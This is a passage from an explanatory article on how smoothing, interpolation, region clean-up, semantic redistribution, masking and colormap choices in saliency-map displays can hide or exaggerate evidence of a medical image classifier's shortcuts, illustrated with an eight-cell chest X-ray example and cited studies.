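The table shows how smoothing can go wrong on the eight-cell X-ray. It lists the raw scores, a plain three-cell average, and a gentler average with weights ¼, ½ and ¼. Both averages treat scores beyond the edges as zero.

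| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | marker | marker | marker | background | lung | lung | lung | lung |
| Raw score | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| Plain average | 2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4 | 3.7 | 2.3 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Weighted average | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3 | 5.3 | 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

After the plain average, the brightest cell is empty background. Its raw score was 0, but its averaged score includes a third of the neighboring cell's 10. Cell 8, which slightly raised the pneumonia score, now looks like the strongest evidence against pneumonia. The lung's total falls from 8 to 4.3 and the marker's from 8 to 6.3, while the background's rises by 4. An overseer might reasonably conclude that the model was using the gap between the marker and the lung.

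The weighted average covers the same three cells and keeps the peak in the lung, but the second-brightest cell is now in the background. Small choices in the code also change the result. The plain average assumes zeros beyond the ends of the row, which loses 1.3 points of attribution. If the software repeats the edge cells instead, the total stays at 16 and cell 1 rises from 2 to 3. If it takes absolute values before the plain average, the brightest cell is cell 6, whose raw score was 1.

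### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

Blurring a raw map does no harm if the speckle is meaningless, but it hides real information if the model uses those scattered pixels. Researchers have debated which is true since Smilkov and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2017. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

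Smilkov and colleagues favoured the view that the speckle is mostly meaningless local variation. They gradually added noise to an image, keeping it too faint for a human to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply. If the gradient varies that much between images that look identical, its value for any one of them is a poor summary of how the pixel affects the network's output.

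*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the speckle to the way image networks shrink their data. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, and striding skips positions. Both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The pattern also appeared in untrained networks, so training can't be its main cause. It weakened when the researchers replaced max-pooling with averaging.

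In a small example from *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), a layer moves across a uniform image in steps of two pixels, multiplies the four pixels in each block by 1, 1, 1 and −1, and adds up the results. The gradient is −1 at one pixel in every block and 1 at the other three, so the map has a regular pattern although the image has none. But the gradient is accurate, because brightening one of the −1 pixels would lower the output. The pattern is an artefact only in the sense that it comes from the architecture and not from anything the network has learned.

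The same distinction matters for an experiment in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019). The researchers replaced the top left corner of every training image with a patch of random pixels, which carried no information about the label. The trained network's gradient maps still highlighted the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful, and that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. However, a non-zero gradient means that changing the patch would change the score at least slightly. The network had not learned to ignore the patch, and an auditor might want to know that. Kim and colleagues also warn that their result doesn't show that all the noise is irrelevant.

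*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that the speckle is real. Most image networks use an activation function called ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. The researchers trained networks that were identical except for how much they rounded off this corner, then measured the average spatial frequency of the gradient maps, which is higher for speckled maps. In one comparison, the average frequency fell from 0.390 with ordinary ReLU to 0.202 with a rounded version. They conclude that noisy gradients reflect the network's reliance on fine detail. Their theorem for this link depends on an idealised model of networks, but the experiment shows that changing the network can remove much of the speckle without any processing of the map.

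These accounts are compatible, since pooling can add a checkerboard to the gradient of a network that also relies on fine texture. This is difficult for an overseer when the network uses a shortcut that is itself a fine texture, such as the grain of one hospital's scanner, because smoothing the map would hide evidence of the shortcut along with the checkerboard. The overseer can check for such a shortcut by removing the fine detail from the X-ray and running the model again. If the score changes a lot, the overseer should not treat the speckle as noise.

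### Enlarging a coarse grid

Grad-CAM maps, by contrast, contain too little detail, so the software has to invent some. For many networks the grid is only 7 × 7, which gives one number for every 1,024 pixels when it is stretched over a 224 × 224 image.

The simplest way to enlarge the map is to repeat each number across its square, which gives visible blocks. Even these blocks overstate the map's precision, because a cell in a late layer also responds to pixels well outside its own square. Bilinear interpolation places each number at the centre of its square and blends gradually between centres. Bicubic interpolation uses a smoother curve and can overshoot, producing values higher or lower than any in the grid.

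Suppose each of the eight cells is 32 pixels wide and the software interpolates linearly. The displayed score then rises steadily from 0 at the centre of the background cell to 10 at the centre of the first lung cell, reaching 5 at the border. A contour drawn at 3 would run through the background about 6 pixels from the lung. It would look like a measured boundary, but the method computed nothing at that scale. If the designer raised the contour level to 4, the line would move about 3 pixels towards the lung, and a reader might mistake the shift for an anatomical finding.

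Getting real detail requires more runs of the model. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) presents a method for very large images, such as microscope slides of lymph nodes. A 16 × 16 grid over an image 8,192 pixels wide has cells 512 pixels wide, each of which could easily hide a small tumour. The method covers one region at a time and measures how much the score changes. It then divides the regions that matter into quarters and repeats the test. On whole slides it needed a median of 176 runs and ranked tumour patches above normal ones about 95% of the time.

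This search can miss evidence that appears in two regions, because covering either one may leave the score unchanged, and the method may then never search inside them. But when it draws a small region, it has tested a region of that size, which interpolation never does.

### Opening, closing and outlining

Designers who want clean regions usually start from a thresholded mask. They then tidy it with two image-processing operations that each slide a small shape, such as a 3 × 3 square, across the mask.

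*Opening* shrinks every region by the shape, then grows back whatever is left. A region too narrow to contain the shape disappears. With a 3 × 3 square, opening deletes isolated specks and any line two pixels wide, however long. Such a line might be a hairline fracture or a stroke in a hospital's printed initials.

*Closing* grows the regions first and then shrinks them. It fills holes and gaps that are too narrow to contain the shape, so it can merge two separate findings into one. This switches on cells that the threshold had left out, and scientific journals restrict adding to images in this way.

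In the eight-cell example, thresholding at 15% of the maximum left only cells 1, 2, 3 and 5. The order of the two operations then decides what the reader sees:

| Clean-up with a three-cell shape | Cells left on |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Opening, then closing | 1, 2, 3 |
| Closing, then opening | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Applying opening first deletes the isolated lung cell, so the model seems to use only the marker. Applying closing first fills the background cell between the marker and the lung, so the two look like a single region. The designer could describe both versions as "morphological clean-up".

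Outlining keeps only the border of each region, so the image underneath stays visible. This may be why the ophthalmologists preferred outlines even though they missed more features. But an outline doesn't show strength. If the designer outlines the original mask, cell 5 with its score of 10 gets the same line as the marker cells with scores of 2 and 3. Many programs also drop regions below a minimum area to avoid clutter, and this removes both small lesions and small shortcuts.

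### Whether smoother maps are more faithful

Smilkov and colleagues relied on visual judgement because they had no ground truth for what a map should show. Muzellec and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness by adding pixels to a blank image in order of attribution, then removing pixels from the original in the same order. If a map ranks the pixels well, the model's score should rise quickly in the first test and fall quickly in the second. Their measure subtracts the second result from the first, so higher is better.

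They removed fine detail either from the gradient before computing the attribution or from the finished map. The table gives their results for one network, ResNet50.

| Method | No filtering | Finished map filtered | Gradient filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| SquareGrad (averages squared gradients) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

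By this measure, filtering the finished map often helps, and filtering the gradient usually helps more. However, Muzellec and colleagues chose the amount of filtering that maximised this same measure, though on different images. The best amount varied with the network and the attribution method. On a second measure, which hides random sets of pixels and compares the drop in the network's score with the hidden pixels' attributions, filtering made almost no difference. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the second measure's bias towards fine detail, since randomly scattered pixels scored 0.31 on it and random smooth blobs only 0.14.

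The first measure might have the opposite bias, because adding pixels in solid patches produces more natural images than adding scattered dots. Muzellec and colleagues checked this with the same random maps and found no advantage for blobs. But their blobs were in random positions, so the check can't rule out an advantage for blobs that cover the object.

Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the same change as a loss. Their "explanation gap" measures how far a method shifts the map's average frequency from that of the raw gradient. For the ordinary ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the frequency from 0.390 to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. For the network with the rounded activation, the gap was only about 0.005 because there was little speckle to remove. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both large pretrained networks they tested. The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so treating the gap as a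 loss assumes that the raw gradient is right, which Muzellec and colleagues dispute.

It is more useful to judge smoothing by what the map is for, as Ye and Farnia (2024) do in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. They trained networks on two separate halves of ImageNet and compared the networks' maps of the same photograph. The raw gradient maps differed considerably, but the SmoothGrad maps were much more alike. Ye and Farnia also proved that more noise lowers an upper bound on how much a map depends on the particular training data, but raises an upper bound on its distance from the raw gradient. They recommend stability for scientific discovery, where a finding should hold for any well-trained network, and fidelity to the raw gradient for debugging a particular one. An overseer deciding whether to release a model is usually much closer to debugging, because the audit should find quirks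 that only that model has.

One smoothing level may not suit every case. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) compares four levels of gradient smoothing in a related task, generating images that strongly activate one part of a network. Light smoothing looked best for most of the network's raw channels. Features extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into more distinct components, looked best without smoothing, and any smoothing quickly blurred one feature's cable-like diagonal lines. The researchers judged these results by eye.

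Some comparisons also make it hard to tell how much of a method's score comes from smoothing. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), one of the competing methods keeps its default post-processing, a Gaussian blur followed by an edge-preserving smoothing filter, so its result reflects both the method and the post-processing. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) scores how well a map's edges line up with the image's edges, and acknowledges that smooth maps can do well on this measure and noisy maps can do badly. A map can score well by following the image's edges even if the model does not rely on them.

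People's ratings have a similar limitation, because higher trust in a classification is good only if it is warranted. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a study in which 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from three kinds of network, one of them trained with built-in smoothing. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

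### Choosing and recording a width

For a blur, the sensible starting point is the smallest feature that the overseer needs to see. Imagine a square feature of width $w$ with a uniform score and nothing around it. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves its centre with this fraction of the original score:

$$\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)\right]^2$$

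The fraction is 91% when $\sigma$ is a quarter of the width, 47% when it is half the width and 15% when it equals the width. A metal token 12 pixels wide stays clearly visible with a $\sigma$ of 3 pixels but nearly vanishes with a $\sigma$ of 12. A large patch of lung would keep almost all its brightness in both cases, so the wider blur would make the token look less important relative to the lung. A reasonable upper limit for $\sigma$ is a quarter of the width of the smallest relevant feature.

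SmoothGrad has no equivalent rule because its $\sigma$ is an amount of brightness, not a distance. The safest approach is probably to compute the map at several noise levels, including zero, and keep the unsmoothed version available. If a marker is visible without noise and gone at 20%, the overseer should investigate before anyone picks a level for the display. Whoever picks the level should do so using other images, since it is easy to keep adjusting a picture until it looks right.

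The record of a smoothing setting needs to include its units. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives both of its SmoothGrad settings, 20 samples and a $\sigma$ of 0.1. A $\sigma$ of 0.1 is 10% of the range if pixels run from 0 to 1, but about 2% if they run from −2.12 to 2.64, as they do after a common ImageNet normalization. Danese and colleagues blur one component of their map with a $\sigma$ of half a patch, which is 7 pixels on a 224-pixel image and 256 pixels on an 8,192-pixel one. Some software specifies a blur by its full width at half maximum instead, which is 2.35 times $\sigma$.

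A complete record for a blurred Grad-CAM display might read: "7 × 7 grid, enlarged to 224 × 224 by bilinear interpolation, then Gaussian blur with σ = 3 image pixels, edge values repeated, before clipping; no opening or closing." For SmoothGrad, the record should give the noise level as a share of the pixel range, the number of copies, how the software handled out-of-range values, and whether it took absolute values before or after averaging.

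## Moving credit onto objects and named regions

Semantic redistribution deliberately moves attribution from pixels or time steps onto named units, such as a lung, a dog's ears or one wave of a heartbeat, whereas blurring and region clean-up move it between neighbouring cells regardless of what the cells show. Displays for language models do something similar to semantic redistribution when they join word pieces into words or group related features in a graph.

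Designers move credit onto objects and named regions because people don't usually reason in pixels or time steps. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cardiologist reading one heartbeat on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The cardiologist sees a small P wave, a tall spike called the QRS complex and a rounded T wave, each with its own medical meaning. Two samples in the example have the same height but lie in different waves, so a high score for "sample 137" means little until someone works out which wave it is in.

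Regional totals can also be more reliable than the scores they replace. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) built functions of two pixels in which changing either pixel sharply lowered the output. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels no credit, because its scores also depend on how the function behaves far from the input. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the pixel scores for "cat" were both positive and negative, but their sum was positive over the cat and negative over the dog.

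### Sums and averages

For a region $r$ containing $|r|$ cells, the simplest operations are the sum and the average:

$$A_r = \sum_{i\in r} a_i \qquad\qquad \bar a_r = \frac{A_r}{|r|}$$

Summing attributions within regions preserves the total if every cell belongs to exactly one region. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* states this condition for groups of input features, such as groups of genes. When the groups leave some features out, the 2021 paper's method adds a residual group for them and rescales the results to restore the total. Rescaling can't restore the right shares if two groups count the same cell.

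In the eight-cell X-ray, the marker and the lung have equal totals, but the marker averages 2.7 and the lung averages 2. Colouring the display by regional average therefore makes the marker the brightest region. An overseer who had seen only the strongest cell, which is in the lung, would now notice the shortcut.

Averaging favours small, intense regions, which helps here, but it can understate a large, faint shortcut. If the sea behind a ship covers 100 cells with a score of 0.5 each, it contributes 50 points in total but averages only 0.5, so the display would rank it below almost anything on the ship.

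Both measures depend on where the boundaries lie. If the software splits the lung into cells 5–6 and cells 7–8, their averages are 5.5 and −1.5, and the marker drops to second place although no cell's score has changed. Kapishnikov and colleagues reduce this dependence by segmenting each photograph six times with different settings. They then rank regions by repeatedly adding the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area.

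Merging regions can also mislead. When Menadjiev and colleagues explained 40 abnormal heartbeats, the QRS complex had the highest average total, 5.07, and the flat background came second with 3.42. But the background total combined six separate stretches, none of which averaged more than 0.89. The researchers split the bar in their chart to show this.

Opposite signs also cancel within a region. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average the scores in each segment before taking the absolute value, so that segments with consistent signs rank above those with mixed signs. This makes sense if the mixed signs are noise, but a region with scores of +10 and −10 averages to zero, the same as a region that has no effect on the model's output. Showing the positive and negative sums separately, +12 and −4 for the lung in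 the example, avoids this problem.

### Spreading a total back over the parts

A regional total is a single number, so a designer who wants a picture with detail has to spread it over the region again. The usual way is to choose a profile $p$ of non-negative weights and give each cell its share:

$$a'_i = A_r\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in r} p_j}$$

The new scores in each region add up to $A_r$ for any profile. The table compares a flat profile, which gives every cell the regional average, with a profile equal to the size of each raw score. It also includes a lung mask, which deletes everything outside the lung.

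| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | marker | marker | marker | background | lung | lung | lung | lung | |
| Raw score | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −4 | 1 | 16 |
| Flat profile | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Profile by size | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Lung mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −4 | 1 | 8 |

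The two profiles give identical results for the regions but different results within them. The marker is brightest under the flat profile. Under the profile by size, the peak returns to cell 5, and cell 7, which counted against pneumonia, becomes the second-strongest lung cell in favour of it.

Menadjiev and colleagues' method, GRAIL, first computes credit for whole regions of a signal and then spreads it over the time steps. By default it uses an occlusion profile, which gives more weight to time steps where hiding a short stretch of the signal changes the model's output more. The researchers compared six profiles (one flat, three based on occlusion and two based on gradients) on synthetic signals in which they knew the informative intervals.

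They measured faithfulness by replacing regions with plausible substitutes and checking whether the regions with more credit had more effect on the output. All six profiles scored 0.620 when the method received the true regions and 0.582 when it had to find them. The scores had to be identical because the measure uses only the regional totals, which the profiles don't change.

The pictures did change. With the true regions, a score for how well the highlighted time steps matched the informative intervals ranged from 0.523 to 0.634. The flat profile scored highest but was worst at placing its peak inside the right interval. On real heartbeats with regions marked by cardiologists, where the researchers tested only localisation, this score ranged from 0.406 to 0.688.

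On the synthetic signals, they also tried an adjustment that reordered the regions. It lowered faithfulness from 0.620 to 0.561 with the true regions and from 0.582 to 0.534 with discovered ones, while localisation stayed the same. The faithfulness score can therefore detect credit in the wrong region, but not in the wrong place within a region. If a cardiologist sees a bright peak halfway up the QRS spike, a high regional score is no evidence that the model used that point.

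### Masks that remove everything else

Multiplying by an object mask looks similar on screen but discards attribution:

$$a'_i = m_i\,a_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if cell } i \text{ is inside the object}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example, the lung mask deletes half of the total and leaves only the lung visible. Coverage, which counts magnitudes, is still 67% because the lung contains both a large positive and a large negative score. The marker's cells are blank, so a reader would naturally conclude that the model didn't use them.

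Zhang, Zhu and Luo (2025), in *SegX*, apply this operation to skin photographs and chest X-rays. They keep the top 5% of an attribution map, then multiply it by a mask of the clinically relevant area that a second network has drawn. They were motivated by Grad-CAM maps, shown in their opening figure, in which the classifier gives too much weight to the background. The mask removes the background from the map but does not change the classifier, which still uses the background.

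In their tests, masking increased the overlap between the map and the relevant area for every network and attribution method. The gains were small, such as from 0.176 to 0.188 on skin photographs and from 0.033 to 0.035 on X-rays. A gain is almost guaranteed, because an accurate mask removes only the parts of the map that lie outside the relevant area. The overlap would rise even if the classifier relied entirely on a hospital marker, as long as the map had a few stray scores in the lung.

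Some methods use a mask to decide what to test. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, look for the smallest change that would switch a classifier's prediction. They replace patches of features from one bird photograph with patches from a photograph of another species until the prediction switches. To choose the patches, they multiply an attribution map by a segmentation of the bird, so every patch outside the bird gets a weight of zero and the search skips it.

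This makes the search faster and the results easier to understand. In one comparison, the average number of replacements fell from 3.5 to 3.0, and more of them contained a recognisable part of the bird. But if the classifier identified a gull by the water behind it, the method would never try replacing the water and would instead present whichever part of the bird changed the answer.

*XAI-CLIP* (2026) also confines its tests to clinically relevant regions of medical scans. It hides between 500 and 2,000 patches instead of about 10,000, which saves a lot of computing time. But it computes no scores outside the chosen regions, so an overseer can't recover the missing evidence from a raw map, as they could with SegX.

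### Boxes with a margin

A bounding box needs less work than an exact outline, and designers often add a margin to catch attribution that spills over an object's edge. With $B_o$ as the box around object $o$ and $k$ as the margin, the object's score is

$$A_o = \sum_{i\in B_o^{+k}} a_i$$

where $B_o^{+k}$ is the box extended by $k$ cells on every side. Boxes can overlap, and they rarely cover the whole image, so this operation can both count attribution twice and lose some.

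If the hospital had printed its marker one cell further right, directly beside the lung, a one-cell margin would have added the last marker cell to the lung's box and raised the lung's score from 8 to 10. It would also have added the strongest lung cell to the marker's box and raised the marker's score from 8 to 18. The two scores would then total 28, although the whole image has only 16 points.

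Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, tested whether attributions from CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with text, resemble human eye movements. In a well-known experiment, people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at a cake before anyone mentioned it, while "the boy will move" didn't single out the cake. Shankar and colleagues set negative attributions to zero, scaled the rest to sum to one and added up the scores in a box around each object, with a margin of one image patch.

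After this processing, all four models favoured the expected object significantly more after a verb like "eat". Without normalisation, none showed a significant effect. Shifting the scores upwards instead of deleting the negative ones produced an effect in three models, and applying a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares, produced an effect in two. The researchers report all these results and conclude that negative scores are unreliable or at least uninformative for this task. They also excluded a fifth model because its attribution to the expected object was negative.

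These choices are easier to defend in a study of human gaze than in an audit. The researchers wanted to know whether any simple processing could reproduce a known human pattern. An auditor who did the same would be tuning the displays to people's expectations and dropping the model that didn't fit.

The order of the steps also affects the scores, and the paper describes two different orders. In the main text, the researchers delete negative scores patch by patch before pooling, but the appendix formula deletes them after pooling. In the eight-cell example, the lung's score is 12 if the software deletes negatives first and 8 if it pools first.

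### Computing credit for regions in the first place

Adding up cell scores afterwards is different from measuring how much a region contributes as a whole. For example, a model might output 1 only when two lung cells and one marker cell are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each cell has a Shapley value of ⅓, so adding the scores within each region gives the lung ⅔ and the marker ⅓. If the method treats the lung and the marker as two players from the start, each gets ½, because neither has any effect without the other. Adding cell scores makes the marker look half as important as the lung only because the lung contains more cells.

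*groupShapley* (2021) gives conditions under which the two calculations agree. Roughly, the groups must be independent, and the model must split into separate parts that each use one group. A network that evaluates the lung and the marker together doesn't meet the second condition. A caption that reads "contribution of the lung" should therefore state whether the software computed the value for the lung as a whole or added up the values of its pixels.

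Computing credit for regions requires deciding what the input looks like when a region is missing. Blacking out a lung, for example, produces an image unlike any real X-ray. GRAIL generates a plausible replacement for each missing stretch of signal, and Menadjiev and colleagues argue that a fixed filler, such as a flat line, often dominates the explanation. Sarpong and Commey consider the definition of a missing feature to be often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Regional credit therefore has its own assumptions, but redistributed cell scores depend on both the cell-level method's assumptions and the segmentation.

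### How a shortcut disappears into an object

The main danger of redistribution is that the named regions cover only what somebody expected to matter. Attribution from anything else must be assigned to a named neighbour, put in a leftover category or dropped.

Suppose the hospital marker overlaps the patient's shoulder, and the segmentation distinguishes only "chest" from "background". If all eight cells fall inside the chest, the display gives the chest 16 points and the background none. The operation conserves the total and coverage is 100%, yet the display shows credit for the marker as credit for the chest, so conserving the total doesn't guarantee that credit is labeled correctly.

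This can happen in many real images. Sourget and colleagues found that their SHAP maps gave credit to a pacemaker. A pacemaker's wires run into the heart, so a segment called "heart" would receive some of that credit. They also gradually widened the lung area shown to a network, and its accuracy came close to normal only once the area extended well beyond the lungs. They suggest that the network may use things near the lungs or at the edge of the image. A wide margin around a lung mask would relabel some of that evidence as lung.

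A strict mask would hide a network's use of image areas outside the lungs. Even the networks that Sourget and colleagues trained and tested on X-rays with a box blanked out around the lungs recognised pneumonia with a score of at least 0.74, where 0.5 is chance.

Naming a region can also make a weak finding sound definite. *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) divides a heatmap for brain tumours into separate regions, then uses an atlas of the cortex to give each one an anatomical name. Such an atlas has no entry for lettering in the corner of a scan, so an overseer should find out what the software does with a highlighted region outside the brain.

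An explanation can also hide a model's reliance on inputs outside the signal it displays. Menadjiev and colleagues studied a model that uses an ECG and the patient's age and sex to detect thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. Cardiologists identify this thickening mainly from the QRS complex, a part of the ECG. When the explanation covered only the signal, the QRS complex ranked first in 57.5% of 40 cases. When age and sex could also receive credit, that figure fell to 32.5%, and age ranked first in 62.5% of cases. Age may be a legitimate clue, since normal ECG readings change with age, but an overseer would want to know that the model often relied on it more than on any part of the heartbeat.

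### Using the overlap as a warning

Zhang, Zhu and Luo recognise that masking can lead doctors to overestimate a model's reliability. They pair the masked picture with a score for how much the original map overlapped the relevant area, and suggest that a low score should alert the doctor. With Grad-CAM maps of one network on skin photographs, the average overlap was 0.112 for correct predictions and 0.015 for incorrect ones. With SHAP maps of the same network, the averages were 0.133 and 0.122, too close for the score to be much use as a warning.

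A much larger study suggests that this kind of warning doesn't carry over to new hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, evaluated two networks on 303,768 decisions each, using X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest region $R$, allowing for its size:

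$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside } R}{\text{share of the image that } R \text{ covers}}$$

An evenly spread map has an $E$ of 1. In the eight-cell example, let $R$ be the lung and count only positive scores. The lung then has 60% of the attribution and half the cells, so $E$ is 1.2. The map looks slightly concentrated on the lung even though the marker supplied half the score.

At the hospital where the networks were trained, 63.6% of the findings that one network reported in the evaluation set were wrong. Among the half with the highest $E$, 64.8% were wrong. In Vietnam, the same selection lowered the error rate from 56.6% to 50.3%, but selecting by the network's own confidence lowered it to 42.1%. Adding $E$ to a confidence-based warning system helped negligibly at best, and it made the system worse for one network in Vietnam because the relationship between $E$ and correctness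 had reversed.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether $E$ identifies wrong answers, not whether it identifies shortcuts. A network that relies on a hospital marker may be right most of the time at the hospital where it learned the marker. A large share of attribution outside the anatomy is still a good reason to investigate, but a small share doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### When redistribution helps an overseer

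Redistribution is most useful when an overseer has to review hundreds of maps, because a shortcut may appear in a different place each time. Hinns and Martens demonstrated this with photographs of horses and zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs and trained a series of networks, each with a larger share of watermarked zebras than the last. For every test image they averaged the attribution within named segments such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark", then combined the results in a table.

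The watermark clearly stood out in the table once 15% of the zebra photographs had one. Accuracy was little help in detecting the problem at that point, since even at 25% it differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without watermarks. Averaging the maps by position would have spread the watermark's credit over four corners, but the table grouped it under one name.

This worked because the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of segments. For their earlier experiments on ordinary ImageNet photographs, they had asked ChatGPT for twelve regions likely to be typical of each class and then edited the lists. A list made that way would probably include a zebra's mane and hooves but not a watermark. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the segmentation and that choosing the segments requires expert oversight.

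A safe regional display should therefore divide the whole image into segments that don't overlap, with at least one segment for everything that nobody named. Features already suspected of misleading models, such as printed markers, medical devices and image borders, should have their own segments. If the leftover segment receives a large share of the credit, somebody should examine its contents before relying on the rest of the display.

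The designer should fix the segments before seeing the attributions. Repeating the ranking with a second segmentation then shows whether it depends on the first. The same check applies to margins, which vary widely. Hinns and Martens extend their segments by two pixels, and Kapishnikov and colleagues by five. The gaze study uses a margin one patch wide, which is 14 or 16 pixels. That is enough to include a small metal token beside a lung in the lung's region.

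A regional display should give sums as well as averages and colour each region evenly unless someone has tested the detail inside it. If a doctor needs to see only the lung, the picture can still include the line "lung 8, outside the lung 8". The overseer should be able to open the raw map from there and see where the other half of the score came from.

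## Choosing colours and overlaying the map on the input

After the software has scaled and cleaned the scores, a colormap turns each one into a colour. *Good Colour Maps* (Kovesi, 2015) describes a colormap as a line through a three-dimensional space of colours. The lowest score gets the colour at one end of the line, the highest gets the colour at the other end, and the rest fall in between.

CIELAB is a colour space designed so that the distance between two points matches how different the two colours look. One axis is lightness, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The other two run from green to red and from blue to yellow, and together they determine hue and vividness. A colormap is perceptually uniform if equal steps in the score look like equal steps in colour across its whole range.

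### Why jet shows edges that aren't there

Jet, a popular rainbow colormap, runs from dark blue through cyan, green, yellow and red to dark red. On the eight-cell X-ray, with values scaled from 0 to 1, the marker cells have values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the strongest lung cell has a value of 1. The table shows the approximate CIELAB lightness of jet's colours at these values and a few others.

| Scaled score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
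|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | dark blue | blue | light blue | cyan | light green | dark red |
| Lightness | 13 | 42 | 69 | 90 | 90 | 25 |

A step from 0.2 to 0.3 raises lightness by 27 points, while an equal step from 0.4 to 0.5 barely changes it. The reader therefore sees bands with borders between them when a score rises steadily across an image. Kovesi traces the false borders in a typical rainbow map to kinks in its path at cyan, yellow and red. Many common colormaps also have flat stretches, which can hide a real feature as large as a tenth of the data's range.

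Jet's lightness also doesn't follow the order of the values. The strongest lung cell is much darker than the two marker cells at 0.3, so on a greyscale printout the marker would look like the main evidence. *CMasher* (van der Velden, 2020), which introduces a collection of colormaps, gives jet as an example of a map that needs a colour bar. With a uniform map whose lightness only rises, readers can order the values without one.

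Lightness matters most in finely detailed maps. The experiments behind CIELAB's distances used large, isolated patches of colour, and Kovesi points out that people are much worse at seeing fine patterns whose colours differ only in hue. They stop seeing such patterns at about 11 or 12 cycles per degree of vision. On a screen 60 cm away, red and green stripes of equal lightness would merge once each was narrower than about half a millimetre, or roughly two pixels on an ordinary monitor. Hue can therefore distinguish the large cells of a Grad-CAM map but not the single-pixel speckle of a gradient map. Kovesi advises spacing a colormap's colours by equal steps in lightness.

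### Colours for signed and unsigned scores

A sequential colormap runs in one direction, usually from dark to light. It suits scores that are never negative, such as absolute values or Grad-CAM scores. A diverging colormap has two hues that meet at a neutral colour, such as white. It suits signed scores, provided the neutral colour falls exactly at zero.

With a sequential map, a reader has to remember which shade stands for zero. In the eight-cell example, with signs kept and a range from −4 to 10, zero falls 29% of the way up the scale and looks like any other dark shade. Cell 7, which counted against pneumonia, would look as if it held no evidence.

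If a diverging colormap darkens equally towards blue and red on either side of white, scores of −4 and +4 have the same lightness and differ only in hue. They would look identical in a greyscale printout, and in a fine-grained map the two colours may blend where positive and negative pixels sit side by side. For pixel-level maps, separate panels for positive and negative scores, each with a sequential colormap, are safer.

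### How much colour mattered in the artery study

The strongest evidence against rainbow maps comes from pictures of arteries. Dangerous deposits are more likely to form where blood exerts little frictional force, or shear stress, on the artery wall. In *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011) had 21 medical students mark every region of low stress in pictures based on real patients' scans. Each student worked with rotatable 3D models and 2D diagrams of the same kind of data. About half saw rainbow colours throughout, and the rest saw a diverging map from red through white to black.

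Harvard SEAS's press release *To diagnose heart disease, visualization experts recommend a simpler approach* (2011) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose from 39% to 91%. Students found 39% of low-stress regions with the 3D rainbow models and 91% with the 2D diverging diagrams, so both layout and colour changed. With 2D rainbow diagrams they found 62%, according to Borkin and colleagues' conference slides. Their paper reports that the diverging map improved the 3D result by about 82%, which implies that students using it found about 71% of the regions.

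| | Rainbow | Diverging |
|---|---|---|
| 3D model | 39% | about 71% |
| 2D diagram | 62% | 91% |

Changing only the colours added 29 points in 2D and about 32 in 3D. Changing only the layout added 23 points with the rainbow map and about 20 with the diverging map. Colour therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the overall improvement.

Each colour group had only about ten students, but the difference between the groups was consistent. If every student who used the rainbow in 2D is paired with every student who used the diverging map, the rainbow user did better in at most one pair. There were only six false alarms in the whole study.

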